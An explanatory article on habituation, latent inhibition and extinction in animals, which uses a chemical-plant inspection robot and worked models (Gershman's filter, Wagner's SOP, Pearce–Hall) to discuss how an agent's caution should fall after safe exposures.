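# Relaxing caution after safe exposure: habituation, latent inhibition and schedules for cautious agents

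## What habituation and latent inhibition are, and why caution has to fall

Habituation and latent inhibition are two effects of repeated exposure to something that has no consequences. In habituation, the animal's response weakens, so a deer that used to bolt at every passing train goes on grazing. Latent inhibition appears only when the thing begins to signal something that matters, such as danger. The animal then learns the new connection more slowly than it would have if the thing were new to it. Psychologists worked out both effects mainly in laboratory animals, but anyone who builds an artificial agent that starts out careful and relaxes with experience has to decide which of these effects it should have.

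### What caution costs

Caution is any behaviour that reduces harm if a danger is present but takes time or effort or means missing opportunities, such as approaching slowly, keeping distance or asking for help. An agent bears these losses at every encounter but benefits only when the danger is real.

Field biologists have estimated how much energy and feeding time birds lose when they are disturbed. Some of the estimates are for waders, shorebirds that feed on tidal flats and roost when the water covers them. According to *Recommendations on How to Use Flight Initiation Distance Data in Birds*, a review of research on how close people can come before birds flee, ten forced flights a day from the roost raise the daily energy use of knots by 4.5% and of sand plovers by 7.8%. The review contrasts this with another calculation, in which it takes 100 to 300 disturbances a day, depending on the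 species, to cut feeding time by 10%. Both could be right, because one measures energy use and the other measures lost feeding time. The effect of disturbance depends largely on how much spare time a bird has to make up the loss. In winter the smaller waders have almost none, because they already spend 90–100% of the available daylight looking for food.

Other animals can shift their activity to quieter times. In *The behavior of Broad-tailed hummingbirds is altered by cycles of human activity*, the birds visited fewer than 20 flowers on weekdays, when people were busy nearby, and more than 40 at weekends. Extra feeding at weekends may make up for much of the weekday shortfall, so the disturbance probably reduces their total feeding by less than half.

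A wary animal is less likely to eat something toxic or run into a predator, but *Neophobia in 10 ungulate species* also lists the drawbacks: the animal misses new food sources and chances to innovate, and it uses energy on vigilance and stress. If the thing it avoids is harmless, an animal that stayed as wary on the hundredth meeting as on the first would keep suffering these drawbacks for very little further protection. Habituation removes most of them. *Why and how the early-life environment affects development of coping behaviours* explains that habituation prevents needless defensive behaviour and frees attention for the stimuli that matter.

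### Neophobia, habituation, latent inhibition and extinction

Neophobia is wariness or avoidance of something because it is new. For example, a small child may refuse a food without ever having tasted it. *Neophobia*, a review of feeding difficulties in children, traces this habit to the protection it once gave against dangerous substances. Researchers usually measure neophobia in experiments as a delay. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) put familiar food beside an object the bird had never seen, timed how long the bird took to touch the food, and subtracted the time it took with no object there. They tested 1,439 birds of 136 species and found that the starting level of caution varied with how the birds lived. Species with narrow diets held back longer than species with broad ones, and migrants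 held back longer than non-migrants, perhaps because they pass through many places and have little time to get to know any of them.

An animal can be wary of something and still approach it. In *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, wild rats approached and investigated new food much more often than familiar food, but they were slower to pick it up, especially on the first day.

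Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that is due to learning, not to tired muscles or adapted senses. Someone who moves into a house by a railway wakes for the night trains at first but later sleeps through them. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) cites an experiment by Kaye and Pearce in which untrained rats reared up or touched the bulb with their snouts or paws when a light came on in the chamber. They did so less and less as the light kept coming on and nothing followed.

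Latent inhibition occurs when earlier exposure to a stimulus without consequence slows later learning that the stimulus predicts something. Painless dental visits may provide an everyday example. According to *A machine learning approach to investigate the role of fear of pain*, people who have had several relatively painless treatments before a traumatic one are less likely to develop dental anxiety. This evidence comes from dental histories, however, and *Study protocol of an investigation of attention and prediction error* notes that no experiment had yet shown the cause. People with many painless visits may be less anxious because they have better teeth or a gentler dentist.

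The human evidence in general is weaker than its volume suggests. Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy (2018), in *Human latent inhibition*, reviewed 59 studies of adults. In 52 of them, people responded more slowly to the stimulus they had already met, but the reviewers judged that none had the controls needed to show that mere exposure was the cause. In many, for instance, participants did a distracting task during exposure, and the task itself could have caused the slowing.

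The evidence from animals is clearer. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, let mice drink sweetened grape Kool-Aid and half an hour later gave them an injection that made them ill. The flavour was new to some of the mice, while the others had drunk it on four earlier days without harm. Two days after the illness, the mice new to the flavour strongly avoided it, but the others still preferred it to water. Four safe exposures were enough to block an aversion that the other mice learned from a single illness. This is often useful, since an animal that falls ill after eating a new food and a familiar one does better to blame the new one, but it is a disadvantage when the familiar food has gone bad.

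Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the expected outcome stops occurring. Harm comes first and safe exposures (encounters that no harm follows) come afterwards, which is the reverse of the order in latent inhibition. A person who fears dogs goes through extinction when they spend many hours with friendly ones, and *D-Cycloserine as an augmentation strategy for cognitive behavioral therapy of anxiety disorders* treats extinction as an essential component of exposure therapy. In the standard laboratory version, a rat or mouse hears a tone and then receives a shock, until the tone alone makes it freeze. The experimenter then plays the tone without the shock, and the freezing declines.

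Extinction does not erase the old fear. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* describes extinction as a new memory that competes with the fear memory, and lists three ways the fear can return: the animal hears the tone in a different place, it receives a mild reminder of the threat, or time passes. Psychologists call the return over time spontaneous recovery, and it also occurs with habituated responses.

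### Telling habituation from fatigue

An animal may respond less without having learned anything. Its muscles may be tired, or its sense organs may have become less sensitive, as a nose does in a room with a strong smell. Spontaneous recovery, the return of the response after rest, is a poor test for learning because it is consistent with all three explanations.

A better test is to bring the response back without giving the animal a longer rest. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* describes such a test in fruit flies. The flies were exposed repeatedly to an odour that makes them jump, until they stopped jumping. Some were then shaken hard for 75 seconds on a laboratory mixer before the odour was presented again. Shaking does not relieve tired legs, yet the shaken flies jumped more than flies that had only been left to recover,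 as one would expect if the flies had learned to ignore the odour and the shaking had undone the effect. The return of a habituated response after a different, usually strong, stimulus is called dishabituation.

The result held only when exposures were at least a minute apart. At shorter intervals, shaking restored no more jumping than waiting did, and the researchers suspected fatigue. They used the longer intervals from then on. Two flies could therefore show similar declines for different reasons, depending on the interval between exposures.

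Another check is to present a different stimulus that triggers the same movement. If the animal responds to it at full strength, its muscles are working normally. The result is weaker evidence about the senses, because the new stimulus may act on different receptors.

### Lubow and Moore's experiment

Research on latent inhibition began with an experiment on sheep and goats that Lubow and Moore published in 1959. At the time, psychologists were trying to work out what animals learn when nothing rewards or punishes them. Rats that had explored a maze without food sometimes learned it faster once food appeared, and sometimes slower. Lubow and Moore simplified the question by studying exposure to a single stimulus.

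The experimenters first presented the stimulus ten times with no outcome. They then followed it with an outcome that mattered to the animal, and counted the trials it took before the animal reliably bent its leg when the stimulus appeared. They repeated this second phase with a stimulus that was new to the animals. According to Byrom and colleagues, learning took 19 trials with the new stimulus and 26 with the familiar one. Ten uneventful exposures therefore delayed learning by seven trials, an increase of more than a third. The animals did eventually learn, but seven extra trials are a serious matter when each one is an injury.

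Lubow and Moore had predicted the slowing because they thought the animals would learn some other response to the stimulus during the first phase, and that this response would interfere with the new one. Later researchers have instead proposed explanations based on attention or memory, and there is still no consensus.

Rescorla tracked learning in rats that pressed a lever for food as it happened, instead of only counting trials to a criterion. One group had already been exposed to the stimulus without consequence. Both groups then received a shock after the stimulus. A frightened rat freezes and stops pressing, so Rescorla measured fear by dividing the rate of pressing during the stimulus by the sum of the rates with and without it. A ratio of 0.5 means that the stimulus makes no difference, and zero means that the rat stops pressing during the stimulus. Both groups began near 0.5, and the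 ratio then fell more slowly in the pre-exposed rats. On the first trial, before any shock, the two groups had behaved alike, with no sign that one would learn more slowly.

A rat can stop moving the first time it hears a sudden loud noise, whether or not a shock follows, while a rat that has heard the noise many times carries on. An experimenter who does not measure that first reaction can easily mistake habituation for latent inhibition.

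### What safe exposure can change: a robot and a valve

Suppose an inspection robot makes daily rounds of a chemical plant, photographing valves to check for leaks. After a refit, it finds a type of valve it has no record of. The valve may be harmless, or it may release hot vapour when something brushes against it. The robot slows down, stops well short, extends its camera a little at a time and asks the operator whether to go on. Nothing happens at this valve, at the next one of the same type, or on the following day's round. Each slow approach delays the rest of the inspection, so at some point the robot ought to stop approaching these valves slowly.

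Its uneventful visits could change four different things.

The most obvious is the visible response: how slowly the robot approaches, how far away it stops, and how often it calls the operator. This response depends partly on the estimated danger, which is the robot's best guess at the hazard rate, the probability of harm per approach given that none has occurred so far. The uncertainty of that estimate is a separate quantity. Two robots can have the same best guess, one from a catalogue entry and the other from years of records, and the first has more reason to be careful. The last quantity is the speed of later learning. Psychologists call how fast a learner updates what a stimulus predicts the stimulus's associability. Sosa and Treviño describe a standard model of conditioning, the Rescorla–Wagner model, that separates this rate from the prediction itself. Each surprise changes what a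 cue predicts, and the cue's own rate helps set the size of the change. The rate is fixed in that model, but in later models it rises or falls with experience.

The four need not decline together. If a film of dirt covers the robot's camera, it may drive past the valves at full speed because it no longer detects them, and a log of its speeds would look the same as if it had grown more confident. This is similar to sensory adaptation. Estimate and uncertainty can even move in opposite directions. A robot that starts out almost certain that valves of this type often vent when touched will, after a few touches that cause no venting, have a lower estimate of the danger but be less certain of that estimate.

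In an animal the four quantities are linked, and an observer can see only one of them and has to infer the other three. In a program they can be separate variables, so a designer can choose which to lower. For example, the robot could be allowed to approach faster while still learning just as quickly from a leak.

The drawback of that choice is that a robot that learns fast about everything will attribute any nearby mishap to the valve, much as a mouse might give up a good food because of an illness with another cause. The variables are also linked. If a learner follows the rules of probability and assumes that the danger never changes, a single leak will move its estimate less as that estimate becomes firmer. To keep such a learner responsive to new leaks, the designer has to build in the possibility that a valve that was safe last month no longer is.

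### The decisions a schedule requires

A rule for lowering caution, or a schedule, has to settle at least five matters. Leaving one out settles it by accident.

1. What may fall. The designer might let the robot drive faster but keep its stopping distance, or let it stop calling the operator while it goes on recording every approach.
2. What counts as evidence. A pass along the far wall says little about what happens when the camera arm touches the valve. Slow approaches that ended well are also weak evidence about fast ones, because the slowness may have been what kept them safe.
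3. How fast caution falls, and whether it falls a little after each safe exposure or in steps once enough of them have accumulated.
4. How far the relaxation spreads. It could cover only the valve the robot has visited, every valve of that type, or anything that looks similar, and a valve of the same type on a hotter pipe may deserve a fresh start.
5. What brings caution back. A leak obviously should. So, perhaps, should a long absence, another refit or an alarm elsewhere in the plant. Animals have some of this built in, since habituated responses partly return with time and after a strong, unrelated stimulus. A robot's caution will do neither unless someone writes it into the program.

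## How repeated exposure lowers a defensive response

Organisms without brains can habituate. *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that lives in ponds, contracts when something jolts it, which interrupts its feeding. If mild jolts keep coming, it contracts less and less (Gershman, 2024, *Habituation as optimal filtering*). The sensitive plant *Mimosa* folds its leaflets at a touch but reopens them in steady rain. The responses of these organisms decline in much the same way, though organisms this different probably do not share a mechanism.

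Thompson and Spencer published a list of these regularities in 1966, and researchers worked with nine of them for decades. In 2007 a group who studied habituation in many species met to revise the list. They substantially changed only a few entries and added a tenth, on long-term habituation. Rankin and colleagues published the revised list in *Habituation revisited* in 2009.

### The ten characteristics

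Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) quote the revised list in full in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*. The list describes how organisms behave, and a robot should not always behave the same way, but each entry raises a question that anyone designing a schedule has to answer.

1. The response declines with repetition until it levels off, often steeply at first and then more slowly. Some responses rise before they fall, and the final level need not be zero. A schedule needs a floor too, such as a speed limit near valves that no number of safe visits can lift.
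2. Spontaneous recovery follows if the stimulus stays away. Flatworms pause when someone rotates their aquarium, and pause less with each rotation. Prados, Fisher and colleagues (2020), in *Short- and Long-Term Habituation of Photonegative and Exploratory Responses in the Flatworm*, cite an early study in which one minute's rest brought the pause back. To copy this, a schedule would have to keep track of time as well as visits.
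3. After a rest, a second series of exposures lowers the response faster than the first did. Prados and colleagues describe an experiment in which Westerman flashed a bright light at flatworms 25 times a day for 16 days. On the first day, more than 30% of the worms contracted during the first five flashes and fewer than 20% during the last five. On the sixteenth day about 25% still contracted at first, but almost none did during the next five flashes. A robot that returns after a long absence could likewise start carefully and relax sooner than it did the first time.
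4. Exposures that come close together lower the response faster or further, and once it has levelled off it also recovers faster. A rule that only counts visits ignores their timing. It would relax as much after twenty passes in one morning as after twenty spread over a month, although the morning's passes probably all happened at the same pipe temperature and pressure.
5. Weak stimuli lose their effect faster than strong ones, and a very intense stimulus may never lose it. By this standard, one rate of relaxation for all valves is a mistake. An uneventful visit to a valve that runs hot should earn the robot less speed than an uneventful visit to a cold one.
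6. Exposures can go on having an effect after the response has stopped falling, for instance by delaying its recovery. Two robots that pass a valve at the same speed may have 20 safe visits behind them or 200, so the program should store that history separately from the speed.
7. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus, and a new stimulus of the same kind gets a stronger response. This bears on how far the robot's relaxation should spread.
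8. Dishabituation brings the response back, as shaking did in the fruit flies. For the robot, an alarm could serve the same purpose.
9. The disturbing stimulus loses this power if it keeps occurring. In a robot that copied the effect, an alarm that went off every Monday would soon stop restoring caution, so false alarms would cost more than the time they waste.
10. Some effects of repetition last for hours, days or weeks. The robot's record of safe visits has to survive a nightly restart.

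### Groves and Thompson's two opposed processes

Repetition can also strengthen a response, an effect called sensitization. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, explained both outcomes with two processes that develop independently in the nervous system and combine to produce the behaviour. According to Florida State University's teaching outline *Dual Process Theory (Groves and Thompson)*, each presentation of the stimulus triggers both processes. Habituation weakens the specific pathway from the stimulus to the response, while sensitization raises the animal's general arousal. The response falls if habituation is larger and rises if sensitization is larger. When arousal builds quickly and then fades while the pathway keeps weakening, the response rises first and falls later.

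This account fits the effect of intensity, provided that strong stimuli are more arousing than weak ones. It also offers a different explanation of dishabituation, in which a strong second stimulus raises the weakened response by adding arousal and need not undo the habituation. The fruit flies that jumped again after being shaken may simply have been more aroused.

An engineer could build this with two variables. One would apply to a single type of valve and fall with each safe visit. The other would apply to the whole robot, rise after any disturbance and decay over the following hours. However, the theory gives no rates for either variable, and with two adjustable curves it can fit almost any result after the fact.

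### Wagner's priming model

Allan Wagner proposed that a stimulus has less effect when the animal's short-term memory already holds an active representation of it, a condition he called priming. His Sometimes Opponent Processes model, or SOP, expresses this idea mathematically by treating the representation as a large set of elements, each of which is inactive, in primary activity (A1) or in secondary activity (A2). In the simulations by Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues, only the elements in A1 drive the response. The stimulus moves inactive elements into A1, from which they decay into A2 and then back to inactivity. An element in A2 cannot return directly to A1, so the stimulus cannot reactivate it until it is inactive again.

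In one simulation, a brief stimulus moves 80% of the inactive elements into A1. At each later moment, 10% of the elements in A1 move to A2 and 2% of those in A2 become inactive. One moment after the peak, 72% of all elements are in A1 and 8% are in A2. By moment 32, about half are in A2. A second presentation at that point can act only on the other half, so the response is about half the size of the first. Almost all the elements are inactive again by moment 250.

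That accounts for habituation that wears off. Wagner explained lasting habituation by the surroundings. If a stimulus keeps occurring in one place, the place becomes a signal for it. On the next visit, the place alone moves elements from inactivity directly into A2, so fewer are available to the stimulus, even after a long rest.

Lasting habituation should therefore depend on where it took place. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that it sometimes does. Prados and colleagues describe one case, a crab that tries to escape when an opaque screen moves overhead. Fifteen passes weakened the escape response for several days, but crabs tested somewhere else showed no lasting habituation. Two hours in the experimental setting before training also impaired habituation, an effect that latent inhibition of the place itself would produce. Similarly,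 Prados and colleagues found that flatworms developed lasting habituation to light only in relatively novel surroundings.

Simulations with SOP also show that a faster decline in response during training doesn't always mean a weaker response later. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated training with a weak stimulus, which activated 20% of the inactive elements, and with a strong one, which activated 80%. The weak stimulus lost more of its effect within the session. But when they tested both at the same medium strength in a later session, the response was lower after training with the strong stimulus, because stronger activation had built a stronger link with the surroundings. To compare robots that practised on easy and difficult valves, a designer should test them all on the same valve.

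The simulations reproduce the general shape of all ten characteristics but are not meant to match any particular set of measurements. For the surroundings to become a signal, the simulations must also assume that each stimulus briefly interrupts the animal's processing of those surroundings. Without this interruption, learning while the stimulus fades cancels the learning that occurred when it arrived.

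These simulations don't represent danger. A stimulus loses its effect because it is recent or expected, so an expected blow would lose its effect just as a harmless stimulus would. Wagner and Vogel later suggested that an aversive stimulus can also condition emotional responses that counteract habituation, but the simulations leave these out.

### Gershman's filter

Gershman asks what an organism should do when it cannot observe directly whether a situation is threatening. It receives noisy signals and has to infer the state behind them, which in his model is the average intensity of the stimulus. Engineers call this kind of inference filtering. The organism holds a best estimate of the state, x̂, and an uncertainty about it, the standard deviation σ. It responds according to the probability that the state exceeds a danger threshold, ψ:

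y = Φ((x̂ − ψ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a point measured in standard deviations from the centre. Φ(0) is 0.5, so an organism whose estimate is exactly on the threshold responds at half strength, or half the time.

Suppose the state is the heat around the robot's valve, which does not change, on a scale where 0 is normal for the plant and 1 is enough to damage the robot. Before the first visit, the robot's estimate is 0 with a variance of 4, and each reading has a noise variance of 4. Because the prior and the readings are independent, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up. The prior contributes 1/4 and each reading adds another 1/4, so after n readings σ is 2/√(n + 1).

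If the readings average 0, the robot's best estimate of the heat stays at 0, and its defensive response falls only because its uncertainty, σ, shrinks. At the start, σ is 2 and the response is Φ(−0.5), or about 0.31. After 3 exposures σ is 1 and the response is 0.16, and after 15 exposures σ is 0.5 and the response is 0.02.

The table adds two other cases, with the same prior and the same noise.

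| Exposures | σ | Response if readings average 0 | Response if readings average 0.8 | Response if readings average 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 63 | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.20 | above 0.999 |

When readings average 2, the robot's estimate rises above the threshold. Further readings then reduce its uncertainty, so it becomes more confident that the valve is dangerous. Its caution therefore increases with repetition, which is sensitization, and explaining this doesn't require a second process.

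When readings average 0.8, which is barely safe, the response rises slightly at first because the estimate moves towards the threshold faster than the uncertainty shrinks. The response takes 15 exposures to return to its starting level and 63 to reach 0.20. A single filter can therefore also produce a response that rises before it falls, a pattern Groves and Thompson attributed to two processes. In a schedule, a valve close to the danger level needs far more safe visits than a cold one.

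The filter's uncertainty depends on how many readings the robot has taken and when, but not on their values, which is a weakness for safety. An extremely hot reading after fifteen normal ones gets a weight of only one seventeenth, compared with one half for the first reading, and it still lowers the uncertainty.

In Gershman's full model the state drifts, so old readings gradually lose their relevance. Uncertainty grows back during a rest, and so does the response. The results depended heavily on the typical timescale he had to assume for the drift. When the state changed almost independently from one exposure to the next, past readings were useless and the model neither habituated nor sensitized. When the state hardly changed, the model still did both, but the spacing of exposures stopped mattering. A designer who copies the filter therefore has to specify how quickly a safe valve can become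 dangerous.

### Rapid and spaced exposure

In the filter, frequent exposures shrink uncertainty quickly, which speeds up habituation to weak stimuli and sensitization to strong ones. According to Gershman, this agrees with what Groves, Lee and Thompson found in cats whose spinal cords were disconnected from their brains. These faster changes do not necessarily mean that the animal learns more from rapid exposure.

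Rapid exposure lowers a defensive response faster than slow exposure does, but the reduction is less lasting. Most experiments test each group of animals at the same interval used in its training. An animal trained with a noise every few seconds is therefore also tested a few seconds after the last noise, and it may respond weakly just because that noise was so recent. In an experiment on startle in rats, published in 1970, Davis varied the interval during training but gave all the rats the same test trials afterwards. Gershman reports that the rats trained at the slower rate responded less on these trials.

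SOP explains the result well. Rapid repetition keeps many elements in A2, so the response falls at once and returns when those elements become inactive again. With spaced repetition, more elements are inactive when the stimulus returns, so each presentation produces more primary activity and links the stimulus more strongly with its surroundings. That link does not fade with time alone. When Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues compared intervals of 8 and 32 moments, the shorter interval gave a larger drop within a session and a larger recovery between sessions.

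Gershman's explanation is less convincing. His simulation reproduces Davis's result, which he attributes to faster recovery after rapid exposure. He argues that low uncertainty speeds up updating as well as sharpening the response. In the constant-state example, however, low uncertainty slows updating because each new reading counts for less. Gershman adds that the balance between the two effects depends on the parameters and the series of stimuli, so the filter does not guarantee the result.

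A simpler reason for a robot to discount rapid exposures is that a valve can change. Suppose the prior variance is still 4, but the heat drifts, so that today's heat and next month's have a correlation of only 0.5. Even if the robot takes so many readings this morning that it knows today's heat is exactly 0, its variance for next month is still 4 × (1 − 0.5²), or 3. Its response next month should then be about 0.28, hardly lower than the 0.31 it started with, and more readings this morning could not reduce it further. Visits spread over several months would at least show how much the heat drifts, and if the heat proved steadier than the designer had assumed, the robot could relax for longer.

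### Exposures after the response has levelled off

In SOP, further exposures can still strengthen the link with the surroundings after an animal has stopped responding. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated series of 4 and 10 presentations. Both series ended at almost the same level of response, but in the next session the response was lower after the longer one. The filter gives a similar result because uncertainty keeps shrinking when the response is already close to zero. The experimental evidence is mixed. Gershman cites two studies with divergent results, one on earthworms and one on the skin's electrical response.

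Even if the effect is real, it may be small. In the valve example where readings average 0, suppose the heat starts to drift when the visits stop, so that each day without a visit adds 0.25 to the robot's variance. The response then takes 3 days to climb back to 0.16 after 15 visits, and 3.75 days after 63 visits. The 48 extra visits delay its return by 18 hours. No number of extra visits could delay it by more than a day, because the variance cannot fall below zero.

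Nicoletti, Bruzzone and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli*, also found a small effect in a very different model. In their model, a signal activates a receptor, and the active receptor increases the number of readout molecules, which represent the response. The readout molecules cause a slow buildup of storage molecules, which inhibit the receptor. Continuing the stimulation after the response had levelled off lengthened recovery by about 5%.

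The study's main measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing a habituating system's response reduces uncertainty about the strength of the signal. With some settings, the response carried more information about the signal after habituation than at the first stimulus, even though it was weaker. The gain was largest when the response had fallen by an intermediate amount, and inhibition that was too weak or too strong reduced it. The settings that gave the most information for the energy used were in roughly the same range.

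The researchers compared the model with recordings from a zebrafish larva that repeatedly saw a looming shape. They selected the roughly 2,400 neurons whose activity followed the stimulus most closely, and the model reproduced the decline in that activity. But they had chosen model settings that were near the peak of information gain and also gave a decline of about the right size. The match therefore shows that a system near that peak can produce activity like that of the fish's neurons, but it doesn't show that the fish itself operates there.

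A designer cannot take a target level of caution from this model, because it assigns value to information about a signal's strength whether or not the signal means danger. But it does give a reason to be careful about what the robot stops doing as it relaxes. If the robot measures heat only when it approaches slowly, every increase in speed also reduces its chance of detecting that the valve has changed. It would be safer to keep the thermometer running as the speed rises.

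### Counting repetitions or estimating danger

The simplest schedule lowers caution a little each time the robot meets the same thing. Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000), in *Novelty Detection on a Mobile Robot Using Habituation*, similarly used a model of habituation to let a mobile robot detect what was new. Repetition is the right thing to track for that job, because something the robot has met many times is no longer new, but it may still be dangerous.

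A counter is sometimes as good as an estimate. In the worked example with readings that average 0, the response after n visits is Φ(−√(n + 1)/2), which depends only on n. Counting gives the right answer there because the valve never changes, every visit is equally informative and all the evidence supports the same conclusion. A counter is also easy to check, because an inspector can read the number of visits from a log and work out how fast the robot should be moving.

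The two methods give opposite results when the readings are bad. A counter that cuts caution by a fifth at each visit leaves it at about 4% of its starting level after 15 visits, whatever the thermometer shows. If the readings average 2, the filter's response rises from 0.31 to 0.96 over the same 15 visits.

The filter can fail if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the designer sets the noise variance at 4 when it is really 16, perhaps because the thermometer is noisier than its data sheet states. After 15 visits with readings that average 0, the robot's response is 0.02 when it should be about 0.14. The robot has relaxed far too early, and it can't detect the error from its normal readings. The designer should measure the noise before the robot starts work and, if in doubt, overestimate it.

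Estimating the valve's heat is the better choice as long as heat gives some warning of a leak. But some valves may give normal readings until they vent. For those, the only evidence is the number of approaches that have ended safely, so the robot has to estimate the hazard rate instead.

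## How safe exposure slows later learning about danger

Wood frogs can show latent inhibition even when the safe exposures happened before they hatched. In *Latent inhibition of predator recognition by embryonic amphibians*, Ferrari and Chivers (2009) exposed some newly laid eggs to the odour of tiger salamanders, which eat tadpoles, every day for five days, and exposed others to plain water. Two weeks after the eggs hatched, they gave the tadpoles salamander odour together with chemicals from injured tadpoles, a combination that normally teaches aquatic prey to treat the odour as a predator's. When they later presented the salamander odour alone, the tadpoles from the plain-water eggs responded defensively, but those exposed to the odour as eggs showed no sign of having learned that it was dangerous.

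*The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators* (Chivers, Al-Batati and colleagues, 2012) describes similar results in other species. Crayfish that had smelled goldfish for two hours over three consecutive days failed to learn that the smell meant danger. So did minnows that had smelled brook trout once a day for six days. In damselfish, however, the effect disappeared when the researchers paired the familiar cue with danger several times. The minnows had only one such pairing, so they too might have learned with more.

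The animals in these experiments may have paid too little attention to learn about the danger, or they may have learned about it without showing it. A designer needs to know which, because the first would be a fault in how a program learns and the second a fault in how it uses what it has learned.

### Attention to familiar things

The Rescorla–Wagner model cannot explain the delay by itself, because its prediction stays at zero throughout safe exposure. Something else about the stimulus has to change, and many theories assume it is associability.

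Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend to a stimulus if it predicts an outcome better than anything else present. *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001) explains how this would produce latent inhibition. When a tone sounds and nothing follows, the rest of the cage predicts this just as well as the tone does, so the tone loses associability. Support for the theory comes from animals that learned to find food by colour while ignoring the direction of lines. They solved a new problem, with new colours and lines, faster if colour was again the useful clue.

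An experiment that Hall and Pearce published in 1979 counts against Mackintosh's theory. A stimulus signalled a weak shock for 60 trials and then began to signal a stronger one. The animals learned about the stronger shock more slowly than animals new to the stimulus. The theory implies they should have learned quickly, because the stimulus had reliably signalled shock.

Pearce and Hall proposed in 1980 that animals attend to a stimulus only while its consequences still surprise them. In their theory, the associability of a stimulus, α, equals the size of the surprise the last time it occurred:

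α = |λ − V|

Here λ is the strength of the outcome, and V is the strength that the animal predicted from everything present. A stimulus with no consequences stops being surprising, and so does one that reliably signals a weak shock. A robot built this way could soon learn to predict the drips from a valve that often drips warm water, and then be slow to learn if the valve began to vent hot vapour.

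### Ten safe visits and then a leak

Taken literally, the equation removes all associability after a single uneventful exposure, because an animal that expects nothing and gets nothing is not surprised. Later versions of the theory avoid this by averaging the latest surprise with the old associability. With one choice of weights, the rule is:

new α = 0.8 × old α + 0.2 × |λ − V|

Suppose the inspection robot uses this rule and α starts at 1 for a new valve. Each safe visit is unsurprising, so α falls by 20%. It is about 0.51 after three visits and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, after ten. If the amount learned is proportional to α, the robot learns about a tenth as much from a first leak after ten safe visits as it would from a leak at a new valve.

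Suppose that leaks occur on consecutive visits, and that each has a strength of 1 and raises the robot's prediction, V, by 0.5 × α × (1 − V). The table compares the effect of further leaks at a new valve with their effect at one that the robot has visited safely ten times.

| Leaks so far | V for the new valve | V for the familiar valve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
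| 3 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

The familiar valve has to leak four times before the robot is as wary of it as it would be of a new valve after one leak. Learning speeds up because each leak is a surprise that restores some associability. The first leak raises α from 0.107 to 0.286. Similarly, the damselfish did learn after repeated lessons.

The restored associability also limits how much a very long safe run can slow learning. Twenty safe visits reduce α to about 0.01, but the robot then needs only five leaks to pass 0.5, and with these settings it would never need more, however long the safe run. Most of the slowing comes from the early visits, so it affects robots with ten safe visits as well as those with thousands.

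### The role of the surroundings

Wagner's SOP model explains latent inhibition in much the same way as lasting habituation. The familiar place has already moved many of the stimulus's elements into A2, and only elements in A1 can form new associations.

If this is right, an animal should learn at normal speed when the familiar stimulus signals danger in a different place from where the exposures happened. Pearce and Bouton cite experiments with several methods that confirm this. The model also implies that time in the cage without the stimulus, after the exposures, should weaken the link between place and stimulus and so restore fast learning. Results on this second prediction conflict, and reviewers disagree about what some of them were. Pearce and Bouton list Baker and Mercier among the researchers who found no such effect, while Byrom and colleagues cite Baker and Mercier as evidence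 for it.

If the slowing effect of safe exposure depended on place, the robot would have some protection. After relaxing about a type of valve in a storage hall, it could still learn quickly that valves of the same type in the boiler house were dangerous. It would have no such protection in the storage hall, where it has made most of its visits and probably drives fastest.

### The expectation that something will happen

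Geoffrey Hall and Gabriel Rodríguez assume that a new stimulus makes an animal expect some event, but no particular one. The expectation may be innate, or it may come from experience, since most things an animal has met were followed by something. When nothing happens, the animal learns to associate the stimulus with "no event", which gradually cancels the expectation, much as extinction does. As the stimulus comes to predict "no event" accurately, surprise disappears and associability falls. The Pearce–Hall theory lacked a reason why the first uneventful exposures should be surprising, and the assumed expectation provides one.

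Liberal, Rodríguez and Hall (2020), in *Inhibitory Properties of a Latent Inhibitor After Preexposure in Compound*, simulated the theory. They set the initial expectation, associability and salience (how noticeable the stimulus is) to 0.4. Each exposure reduces the expectation by the product of the salience, the current associability and the remaining expectation. The first reduction is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, which leaves 0.336. After three exposures the expectation is about 0.24, and with further exposures it approaches zero without falling below it.

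An animal at zero expects nothing from the stimulus, but the stimulus is not a safety signal. A safety signal would reduce the animal's response to something else it had learned to fear. Psychologists check for this by presenting the two together in a summation test, and familiar stimuli usually have not reduced the response. Exposure also slows learning that a stimulus signals the absence of an outcome, although that learning ought to be faster if the animal already regarded the stimulus as a sign of safety. Both results favour loss of attention as the main cause of latent inhibition.

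The theory predicts, unusually, that a familiar stimulus should become a safety signal if it appears beside a new stimulus each time. Each new stimulus adds its own expectation of 0.4 to the total, so the animal learns more when no event follows. With the same starting values, the expectation attached to the familiar stimulus falls below zero on the third exposure, to about −0.07. The familiar stimulus should then pass the summation test.

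Liberal and colleagues confirmed the prediction in rats trained with food, and then in rats that learned to avoid a flavour. In the flavour study, *Assessing the inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor in flavor-aversion learning* (Liberal, Rodríguez and Hall, 2021), one group of eight rats had 16 drinks of a target flavour, vanilla or almond, over two days. A second group had the same drinks with a different extra flavour, such as vinegar or coffee, on each of the day's eight trials. Two control groups did not taste the target flavour before the next stage, when all the rats drank it once and received an injection that made them ill. Two days later, both groups that already knew the flavour drank more of it than either control group, so exposure had slowed their learning.

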